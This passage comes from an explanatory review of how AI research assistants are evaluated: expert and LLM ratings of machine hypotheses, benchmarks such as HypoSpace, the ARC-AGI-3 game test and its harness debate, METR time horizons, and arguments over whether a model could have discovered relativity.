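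Scientists with more citations were slightly less willing to adopt machine ideas, although they rated their quality about the same as other scientists did. The effect was strongest among social scientists. Machine ideas in social science also received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst where experts disagree about basic interpretations, because the models have no consensus to imitate.

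The survey cannot be used to rank machines against people, because it included no ratings of human hypotheses on the same scales. Choosing five dissimilar hypotheses also made the machine ideas look more varied than they would to a scientist in ordinary use.

### Automated judges

One expert spending three minutes on each idea would need 50 hours to rate 1,000 ideas, so developers of AI scientists often have a language model do the rating. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions as the scientists. On every quality, the correlation between each model's ratings and the scientists' ratings was 0.35 or lower (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement). The models mostly gave scores slightly above the middle of the scale and rarely used the extremes, even when the instructions encouraged them to.

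In a second test, the judges had to pick which of two ideas a scientist had rated more highly, so guessing would be right half the time. The comparison included reward models, which developers train to predict what people will prefer.

| Judge | Correct choices on novelty |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% |
| The same model, asked directly which idea is better | 61% |
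| The best existing reward model tested | 51% |
| Bao and colleagues' own reward model for social science | 64% |
| Bao and colleagues' own reward model for biology | 69% |

The 43% is below chance because the model often gave both ideas nearly the same score, so the scores did not identify a winner. Asking it to choose directly raised the figure to 61%, but models' choices in this test changed when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the question. Standard novelty measures, including the distance between embeddings and how improbable the wording is, also did little better than guessing.

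Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' ratings so that it could judge ideas. They compare its accuracy with how often two peer reviewers agreed on which of two conference papers was better, which was 61% of the time. This comparison doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person, because the tasks differed. The reviewers were scoring whole papers, mostly in computer science, and different people had reviewed each paper. In the survey, one scientist rated both ideas in a pair, which removes the differences between harsh and lenient raters. The model was also given that scientist's own hypothesis. Since scientists usually gave lower novelty ratings to ideas like their own, some of the model's success may come from detecting that similarity.

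Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can agree with them as a group. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a summary of the first Stanford experiment, reports that the human reviewers' judgements of the proposals were consistent only 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best automated judge reached 53.3%. Reviewers of finished papers at two leading machine-learning conferences reached 66% and 71.9%.

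Automated judges may also systematically prefer machine-written ideas, which would be more worrying. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested this with research questions. The researchers used language models to reconstruct the questions behind recent, highly cited computer-science papers. They then gave GPT-5.5 the earlier work those papers built on and asked it for five questions of its own. Two experts and two language models compared the reconstructed questions with GPT-5.5's on 50 examples, looking for the less obvious question.

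| Judge | Preferred the paper's question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts thought that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too close to the background papers. Embeddings did not detect this, and by that measure the questions from the published papers were closer to the earlier work than the model's were.

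The scoring method may explain some of the models' preference. In the benchmark's side-by-side test, GPT-5.5 wins if any of its five questions scores higher than the single question from the paper. A judge who scored at random, with no ties, would choose one of GPT-5.5's questions five times out of six. The experts' judgments still differed strikingly from the models', but there were only two experts, and they agreed with each other just 60% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that peer reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and give less weight to novelty than expert reviews do.

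Automated judges could save scientists some reading. GPT-4o ranked nearly 3,000 SciMuse ideas without seeing any of the group leaders' ratings, and about 46% of its top five were ideas the leaders had rated 4 or 5, nearly twice the share in the whole set. But more than half of its top choices did not interest the people they were meant for.

### Papers published since ChatGPT

If scientists use models that rarely propose null hypotheses, null findings might become rarer in the literature. Bao and colleagues looked for this in about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025, using a program to search every sentence of each abstract for claims of no effect. The share of papers with at least one such claim had been rising for years, but it dropped sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The drop was larger in medicine, where scientists use AI more. The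 average content of both fields also shifted faster after the release, and in medicine the range of topics eventually narrowed.

Bao and colleagues attribute these changes to language models, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Many other things changed in the same years, including what medical researchers studied during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Medicine and social science also differ in far more than their use of AI. Even if language models caused the changes, they may have altered only the abstracts and not the research. A chatbot asked to make an abstract more persuasive might drop the sentence about a treatment that had no effect, although the result would still be in the paper. Comparing the full texts of similar papers written with and without AI would help separate these explanations.

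The study also includes a simulation in which heavy use of AI reduces what a field knows. Its designers assumed that AI makes scientists' errors more alike and suppresses null results, so it can show what follows from those assumptions but not whether they are true.

### Truth, radical ideas and newer models

A rating for "probability of being true" records what a scientist believes. Nobody tested the machine hypotheses in the SciMuse or Bao surveys, so the ratings could be wrong in either direction. The second Stanford experiment gave better evidence because the researchers measured how well each method worked, and doing so removed the machine's lead.

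Ratings are least reliable for the ideas that would matter most. Suppose a scientist gives a safe idea 7 for probability and 3 for novelty, and a radical one 2 for probability and 9 for novelty. Based on the averages Bao and colleagues found, she would be about 0.8 points more willing to adopt the safe idea if both were equally feasible and equally similar to her own. This preference is usually sensible, since most improbable ideas are false. But most geologists of the 1920s would have rated continental drift improbable too, so scientists cannot use a low rating to tell a bad idea from a good one that their field is not ready to accept.

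*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tried to generate research ideas that are coherent but unlikely to occur to researchers. In a small survey, people gave these ideas the same overall score as ideas from Claude, 4.025 out of 5. They rated them higher than Claude's for novelty but lower for promise. The survey covered only ten ideas from each method, so either method could be better overall despite the tie.

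Most of the ratings also concern older models. The Stanford experiments used a model from 2024, SciMuse mainly used GPT-4, and all 26 models in the Bao survey came out in 2025 or earlier. The reasoning models in that survey already behaved differently from the chat models, so its results for chat models are a poor guide to current systems. The SciMuse test found no clear improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but it was too small to rule one out. If ratings varied as much as they did in that test, researchers would need about 750 rated ideas per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.2 points.

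## Tests in which a model must explore, infer rules and plan

An examiner who tests a model in an artificial world can mark its answers right or wrong because she wrote the rules, whereas a scientist who rates a hypothesis about the real world usually has to guess whether it is true. If the examiner has kept the rules secret, the model cannot have memorised them.

### Hidden laws and fictitious instruments

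Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, describe two tests they ran at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. In the first, a language model explores five virtual worlds. Each world has about five laws, unlike those on Earth, and between three and six fictitious instruments. A program called Albert organises the work:

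1. An explorer takes some first measurements.
2. A theorist proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment for each.
3. A director picks one hypothesis to test, or submits a theory if it thinks the world is solved.
4. A technician runs the experiment, and the theorist starts again with the new results.

A run can last up to 24 hours. The separate roles help Rowstron and Chadha see whether a failed run had poor hypotheses, poorly chosen experiments or poor execution.

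| World | Laws found by GPT-5.5 | Laws found by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | 3 or fewer in each | 3 or fewer in each |

Scores rose sharply over about six months of model releases, but no model found some of the laws in the last three worlds.

The scoring is generous. Each model gets three attempts at a world, and only the best one counts, so a model that solved a world in a third of its attempts would have a 70% chance of getting full marks. The scoring also doesn't penalise false laws. A theory with three true laws and two false ones scores the same as a theory with only the three true ones, even though a scientist who received the first theory would not know which three to believe.

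The second test, the alloy benchmark, is an engineering problem. The model chooses the amounts of 40 ingredients, and each experiment returns noisy readings of four properties, such as hardness and conductivity. The first 15 experiments do not affect the score, but later ones lower it. The final score also depends on the material's true quality, so a model that relies on a reading that was high by chance will end up with a worse material than the reading suggested. Suppose 100 mixtures all have a true quality of 70, and each is measured once with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest reading will be about 82, but a second reading of the same mixture will average 70.

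Rowstron and Chadha ran each of four models 50 times in each of four configurations. In one, the model had only the instruments. In the others, it could also write code, use general lessons from earlier runs, or do both. These additions brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. In the runs with code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 also had the lessons from earlier runs, it used about 22.

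Many of the failed programs were reasonable in principle but far too large. Some generated hundreds of thousands of candidate mixtures and ran out of time or memory. In one of the better runs, GPT-5.4 responded to a timeout by writing a smaller program that tested two candidates. The material improved substantially, and the model submitted it after 21 experiments. Records left over from earlier runs can spoil a test like this, because the runs then share information and are no longer independent.

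### Finding every explanation that fits

Albert is looking for one correct set of laws. In real research, the data often fit several hypotheses, and a scientist who thinks of only one may never run the experiment that would rule it out.

Suppose a biologist studies three genes, A, B and C. She switches off A, and both B and C change. If there are no loops and no other genes are involved, five causal diagrams fit:

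- A affects B and C separately.
- A affects B, which affects C.
- A affects B, which affects C, and A also affects C directly.
- A affects C, which affects B.
- A affects C, which affects B, and A also affects B directly.

She then switches off B, and C changes. Only the second and third diagrams fit the results so far. Switching off C changes nothing, as both diagrams predict, so after testing every gene she still has two possible explanations.

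*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives language models puzzles of this kind, for which a program can list every valid hypothesis. The test asks for that many answers and calculates three scores. Validity is the share of answers that fit the data, uniqueness is the share that do not repeat earlier answers, and recovery, or coverage, is the share of all valid hypotheses that the model found. If a model answered the five-diagram puzzle by giving the first diagram twice and the second three times, it would score 100% for validity but only 40% for uniqueness and recovery.

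The other puzzles involve stacks of blocks seen from above, whose heights the model must guess, and logical rules that link two parents' traits to their offspring's. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, did well until the number of possibilities grew.

| Puzzle | Valid answers from GPT-5 | Coverage by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams, six nodes | 100% | 99.2% |
| Causal diagrams, 160 valid hypotheses | 100% | 71.2% |
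| Blocks, 27 valid hypotheses | 100% | 98.8% |
| Blocks, 125 valid hypotheses | 100% | 75.2% |
| Inheritance rules, easy | 100% | 100% |
| Inheritance rules, medium | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| Inheritance rules, hard | 65.1% | 48.0% |

GPT-5 found about 71% of the 160 valid causal diagrams. All its answers were valid, but it missed about 46 diagrams because it kept repeating earlier answers. A program that picked valid diagrams at random, without excluding earlier picks, would find about 63%. Grok-4 found 57.7%. In the hard inheritance puzzles, GPT-5 also gave many invalid answers, so repetition explains only part of what it missed there.

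Chen and colleagues explain the repetition with a simple formula. If a model produces a hypothesis with probability p on each try, its chance of producing it at least once in N independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 0.001 and N = 160, the chance of at least one success is only 15%. Tripling the number of tries should raise that chance, but it did not reliably improve coverage of the inheritance rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell by about 10 points.

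The models tended to propose simple rules. In one comparison, none of the seven models found any of the more complex valid rules. Chen and colleagues then asked the models for rules of a specified complexity, starting with the simplest. Four models found some complex rules, but GPT-5's total coverage fell because it had fewer tries left for the simple ones.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Size also affects the results. On data from 13 real yeast-gene experiments, GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every hypothesis that fitted, while three of the other five models found none.

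### HypoBench and ResearchBench

The puzzles in HypoSpace are small enough for a program to list every answer. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on larger collections of data, with 194 datasets across seven real tasks and five synthetic tasks in which the researchers had planted the patterns. The methods found some valid patterns, but as the tasks got harder, the best combination of model and method recovered only 38.8% of the planted ones. HypoBench first appeared in April 2025, so that figure is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

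Marking against a list of planted answers can also penalise a model for reporting a true pattern that is not on the list. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) addresses this with OpenHypBench, which generates data from several causal mechanisms known to the examiner, who can therefore check claims that nobody planted. In one kind of mechanism, the overall trend reverses within subgroups. For example, a drug may seem harmful overall because doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients, even though it helps both mildly and severely ill patients. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) argues that most tests on scientific data still lack a fully specified mechanism to mark answers against.

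Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, used real science instead of an invented world. They took 1,386 papers published in 2024 and had a language model extract each paper's question, its main hypothesis and the earlier papers that inspired it. Other models then had to do three things:

- *Find the inspiration.* The model picked three papers from 75, which included the two or three real inspirations. GPT-4o found 45.65% of them.
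- *Compose the hypothesis.* Given the right inspirations, the best model, Qwen Plus, earned 57.46% of the available marks for covering the original hypothesis's main points.
- *Rank hypotheses.* Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the published hypothesis to an alternative 81.59% of the time.

Picking papers at random would find about 4% of the inspirations. A model that recognised the right topic and then guessed among the real inspirations and the 25 closely related decoys would find about 11%. GPT-4o found many more than either strategy would, so it was doing more than matching topics. Several models ranked hypotheses badly because they favoured whichever came first. Llama 3.1 8B gave contradictory answers on 92% of pairs when the order changed.

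The models tested in ResearchBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models were probably trained on many of its 2024 papers, so a fair repeat of the test would need newer papers.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into a simple turn-based game without stating the rules or the goal. Models in the tests above knew what they were supposed to find, but here the model has to try actions, see what changes and work out what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without instructions or earlier experience of them.

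The score for a level compares the number of actions the model took with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players:

score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. A model that solved every level with 25% more actions than the person would score 64%, so a score in the sixties can reflect extra actions rather than failed levels. The formula ignores how much computation the model does between actions.

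| 2026 | Leading model on ARC Prize's standard test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Before late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The March figure comes from ARC Prize's revised paper. The foundation had first reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The December figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December.

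In the spring, the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often noticed what an action did without working out how the game as a whole behaved. They also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing a game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

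### Why Astra has two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, using a different harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from two:

- *The Standard harness* carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep.
- *The Provider Adapter* preserves the model's reasoning state between moves and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

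The difference is like that between a chemist who continues an experiment from her notebook alone and one who also remembers the work. Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores on the Standard harness. The 99.9% also reflects OpenAI's way of managing Astra's memory.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. It also notes that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so better memory made more difference than extra reasoning. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

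Both scores are correct, but a laboratory choosing a system would care more about the adapter score because it would use the model with its memory features switched on. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all of a provider's customers but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Results with such harnesses may not carry over to new games. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's report on the launch.

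The gap remained in December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the Standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

### Better reasoning or more practice?

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). Scores did rise rapidly, but developers could also train their models on similar games once the format was public.

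The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who built Witness, says this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show how Anthropic trained the model. The check concerns only one model, so it does not settle how much of the later progress came from such training.

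### Opponents and long plans

Strategic reasoning also means taking other agents into account, and none of these tests measures how well a model copes with a rival who adapts to it. Meta's Cicero, an older system, faced such rivals in 2022 when it played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then move at the same time. Meta's paper *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* reports that, over 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. A language model wrote Cicero's messages, but a separate planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, so this success is weak evidence that a language model can plan by itself.

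Language models planned badly in 2023. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4 for plans in simple domains such as Blocksworld, where a planner rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time, and on average only about 12% of its plans worked. In 2024, the reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of a set of Blocksworld problems, but only 52.8% when the researchers replaced the usual words with unrelated ones. The problems were logically the same, so the model was still relying partly on familiar language.

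Models can now finish much longer tasks. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, an adventure game that takes most people many hours. The player must win battles and complete a long series of steps that depend on one another. But the opponents follow fixed programs and many guides to the game are online, so it is a weaker test of strategy than playing Diplomacy against people.

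METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task much faster than a person would. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

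In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need both easier and harder tasks, and too few are hard enough for a model that solves nearly all of them. A newer model could therefore be far better, but METR could not reliably measure by how much.

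A 50% success rate is also low for a project with several stages. If a project required five tasks at the limit of a model's horizon, and any failure ruined it, the model would finish about 3% of such projects, assuming failures were independent and nobody corrected them.

### From designed worlds to nature

Success in these worlds is good evidence that a model could help where scientists already know what to measure and can repeat experiments cheaply, but much weaker evidence that it could help where nobody knows which quantities matter. Albert receives instruments that can reveal the hidden laws, and its designers made sure there were laws to find. Kepler had no guarantee that a simple law existed, and other scientists have spent years looking for one where there was none.

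The rules also come from people, or from models trained on human writing. A model may easily come up with a law it has never seen, because the test's designers built the law from familiar concepts. Rowstron and Chadha worry that if language models help create the worlds, the tests may unintentionally favour those models. In Boden's terms, the model would be exploring a conceptual space that the designers had already laid out.

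Mistakes are also more serious in a laboratory, where a wrong experiment can use up a rare sample or several months, than in ARC-AGI-3, where a wrong move lowers the score. Astra's ability to solve games in few actions could be valuable in laboratories, provided it does not depend on every action giving a clear and immediate result.

Tests in artificial worlds can also underestimate a model's ability. Albert's laws contradict those on Earth, so knowledge of chemistry that would help a model in a real laboratory can mislead it here. A poor score might mean that the model cannot work out rules from experiments, or only that it is too slow to give up familiar ones. Testing the same model in a world with familiar laws and in one with altered laws would help separate these explanations.

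ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will include tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones. The examiners may not have anticipated a new idea when they wrote the marking scheme, a problem that ARC-AGI-3 mostly avoids.

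## Could a machine have found relativity? The argument and the experiments

Researchers can also test a machine by withholding a discovery that people have already made and seeing whether the machine makes it too. They usually choose Albert Einstein's theory of relativity. His special theory, from 1905, made time and distance depend on how fast the observer is moving. His general theory, from 1915, explained gravity as the curvature of space and time. Both were transformations in Boden's sense, because each dropped a rule that physicists had taken for granted.

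### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could not have invented general relativity, even with everything Einstein knew. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle:

1. A scientist has some experience of the world.
2. She jumps from it to a set of axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. Experience may suggest the axioms, but it does not logically imply them.
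3. She deduces consequences from the axioms.
4. She compares the consequences with experience, and the cycle begins again.

Zahavy thinks a machine could not have reached the axioms of relativity by finding patterns in data, because the data gave almost no sign that Newton's theory was wrong. That theory uses two kinds of mass, one for how hard an object is to accelerate and one for how strongly gravity pulls it. Experiments had shown that the two agreed to about one part in a billion, as the theory required. The only known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the theory predicted. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives the discrepancy as 43 arcseconds per century, which would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A program trained to reduce its prediction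 errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding a planet was a simpler fix than revising the theory of space and time.

Deduction could not have supplied the axioms either, since they are where deduction starts. Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even avoid his worst mistake, which delayed him by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging. A program could have dropped each assumption in turn and found the faulty one much sooner.

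The remaining step, the jump, began with what Einstein called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through deep space. When she lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at once, so they seem to fall at the same rate. Newton's theory explains equal falling on Earth only by assuming that the two kinds of mass are equal. In the lift, no such assumption is needed, because nothing is pulling the objects. Einstein proposed that acceleration and gravity have the same effects in any small region, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Light crossing the accelerating lift follows a curved path relative to the walls, so if the principle holds, gravity must bend light too.

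Zahavy concludes that finding the axioms is the bottleneck, and that language models are structurally unable to get past it because they have only words to work with. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that a language model can pick the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that it can invent a cause nobody has yet put into words. He thinks that doing so in physics requires systems that can act inside a realistic simulation, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift.

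### Weak points in the argument

A machine can look for contradictions between theories as well as errors in data, so the shortage of anomalies matters less than it seems. Einstein was troubled by such a contradiction. Newton's gravity acted at a distance, while James Clerk Maxwell had explained electricity and magnetism by fields that fill space. Zahavy agrees that an AI system could find contradictions like this in the literature, much as it finds bugs in code. In 1907, a program that treated contradictions as errors could have started from this one, but it would still have had to decide whether the problem deserved years of effort and which assumption to give up.

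The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also a clue. A program that looks for the shortest description of the data, as Schmidhuber recommends in his theory of compression progress, could shorten its description by merging two quantities that always agree. Zahavy answers that simplicity often appears only in hindsight, since Einstein went through ten complicated equations before he reached the elegant ones. This is a good objection to a program that rejects any step that lengthens its theory. A program that planned further ahead could accept a longer theory for a while, but it would have far more theories to search.

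The claim that the jump requires physical sensation is the least secure part of the argument. It relies on Einstein's report of how he thought, including his remark that words seemed to play no role. But Einstein had never stood in an accelerating lift in deep space, so he had to work out what the passenger would see. A system might do the same from a written description and the laws of motion. Zahavy offers no experiment showing that models with a simulator make such jumps more often than models without one.

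He also divides the thought experiment into two stages, imagining an observation and then explaining it, and says that the ARC puzzles already test the second. He wrote that in January 2026, before models progressed rapidly on ARC-AGI-3. If explaining is the easier stage, most of what remains is thinking of a situation worth explaining, which is closer to posing a problem than to solving one.

Another reply is that human leaps also reuse available parts. Einstein took the idea of a field from Maxwell and his doubts about privileged frames of reference from Ernst Mach, and needed Grossmann to show him the mathematics of curvature. Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* points out that Charles Darwin borrowed from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, objects that special relativity required physicists to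 abandon existing concepts, not recombine them. But a program can abandon a concept too, if it can list its assumptions and try removing them, as in Wiggins's search through rule sets. Newton had even written down the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone, but a list of such assumptions would have been very long, and this one seemed beyond doubt.

Finally, general relativity is unusual. Quantum theory began with measurements of heat radiation that the old physics could not explain, and Max Planck started by finding a formula that fitted them. A machine that needed data contradicting the existing theory could have used those measurements. So even if Zahavy is right about Einstein, his argument does not establish a limit on scientific discovery in general.

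### An empty category

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, look at many discoveries instead of one. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

| | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is new | A solution or capability | An equation or law | A principle or mathematical framework |
| Human examples | The transistor | Kepler's laws | Calculus, general relativity |
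| AI examples | Predictions of protein structure and weather | A formula for the concentration of dark matter | None |

They also argue that AI has repeated the history of physics in reverse. Ancient astronomers used repeating cycles to predict eclipses without knowing why they happened. Kepler later found equations, and Newton and Einstein found principles from which equations follow. In AI, programs that find equations, such as BACON, came first, and the best-known recent successes are neural networks that predict very accurately but give no equation a person could read.

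The categories can be hard to apply. General relativity belongs in C, but the first exact solution of its equations, which led physicists to black holes, is technically an A. Maxwell used imaginary mechanical vortices to reach his equations, and physicists later discarded the vortices. Kepler believed he had found real causes, but physicists now treat his laws as descriptions. Whether something counts as a framework therefore depends partly on what later scientists do with it, and a machine's contribution from last year has had little time to qualify as one.

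The lack of Category C discoveries by machines is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because people rarely make such discoveries either. If physicists have made 20 in the 340 years since Newton's *Principia*, the chance of seeing none in a typical two-year period is about 89%. Reasoning models have existed only since 2024, so they probably wouldn't have made one yet even if they were as good at this as all the world's physicists together.

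Shalyt and colleagues disagree with Zahavy about what machines lack. They see no fundamental limit on machine creativity and cite AlphaGo's 37th move as one example of it. A program can easily produce new ideas, they say, if it can search a large enough space. The hard part is research taste, the ability to estimate which idea will be worth the work, and they think machines lack it. The best physicists seldom write down how they make these estimates, so models have little text to learn from. The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. A simulator would help a machine that cannot form the hypothesis, but a machine that already has the hypothesis somewhere in a list of 10,000 needs better judgement. Shalyt and colleagues propose several ways to develop that judgement.

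### Theories that go beyond the evidence

*Theory Is All You Need*, a 2024 manuscript by Felin and Holweg, applies a broader version of the argument to business and technology as well as physics. Felin and Holweg say that a language model predicts from past data, whereas people can form a theory that goes against the data and then create new data to test it.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, also declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. They had a theory that divided the problem into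 lift, propulsion and steering, and they used it to decide which experiments to do. LeConte had plenty of data about the weight of birds, which was the wrong thing to study.

Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything people had written. If asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun, it would answer that Galileo was deluded, because most of the books in its training data put the Earth at the centre. It would be more likely to produce text supporting Tycho Brahe's astrology, which many educated people believed.

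Most educated people of 1633 would have given the same answers, so the example does not distinguish machines from people in general. It also misdescribes how a language model uses its training text. The model predicts each word from the words before it, so an idea's overall frequency does not determine what it writes. Given the opening of a letter by Galileo, a good model would continue with Galileo's arguments. It is therefore fairly easy to get the model to produce the minority view, but much harder to get it to recognise that this view is right.

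Besides training models to predict text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. A correct answer earns the reward even if people have rarely given it. In fields where answers can be checked, this weakens the claim that a model can only repeat the consensus. But no program in 1633 could have checked whether the Earth moved. Galileo had seen through his telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's. These phases ruled out Ptolemy's system but fitted Brahe's, in which the Sun goes round a stationary Earth and the planets go round the Sun.

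The Wright brothers also did not need to believe something against the evidence. An inventor can think that a machine will probably fail and still have good reason to build it. If an attempt costs $1,000 and success would be worth $100,000, the attempt is worth making whenever the chance of success is above 1%.

Felin and Holweg admit that they chose flight opportunistically, as a case where an apparently delusional belief turned out to be right. A fair count would include the equally defiant inventors of perpetual-motion machines, who were wrong. Strong convictions may still help a scientist to persist. In his newsletter The Ruffian, Ian Leslie gives the example of Michael Faraday, whose belief in an orderly creation led him to look for unity among apparently separate forces. But a conviction helps only when it leads towards something true, and Kepler's belief in musical proportions led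 him to pursue many patterns that did not exist.

### Better predictions within old theories

Even if AI systems could in principle produce new frameworks, they might make such frameworks rarer. Asimov Press calls this danger "hypernormal science", in which scientists predict more and more accurately within current theories and become worse at asking new kinds of questions.

Its example is the physician William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London. He believed that bad air caused the disease, and he found that deaths correlated strongly with low ground, where bad air would collect. The correlation was real, because low districts were near the contaminated Thames. An AI system trained on his records might have predicted the next outbreak very well, but it would not have found the cause, because Farr had organised his records around air.

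The history of special relativity shows the same problem. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through the ether, while Einstein's theory did without it. At first, both theories fitted the known results about equally well, so a system that scored theories only by fit would have scored them about the same. But Einstein's theory led to further discoveries, including the equivalence of mass and energy.

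Jeannot fears that there will be a flood of incremental results while true changes of framework become rarer, because the systems doing the research are optimised to work inside existing frameworks. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, recognises the pattern from his own life. He was a straight-A student but discovered during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned.

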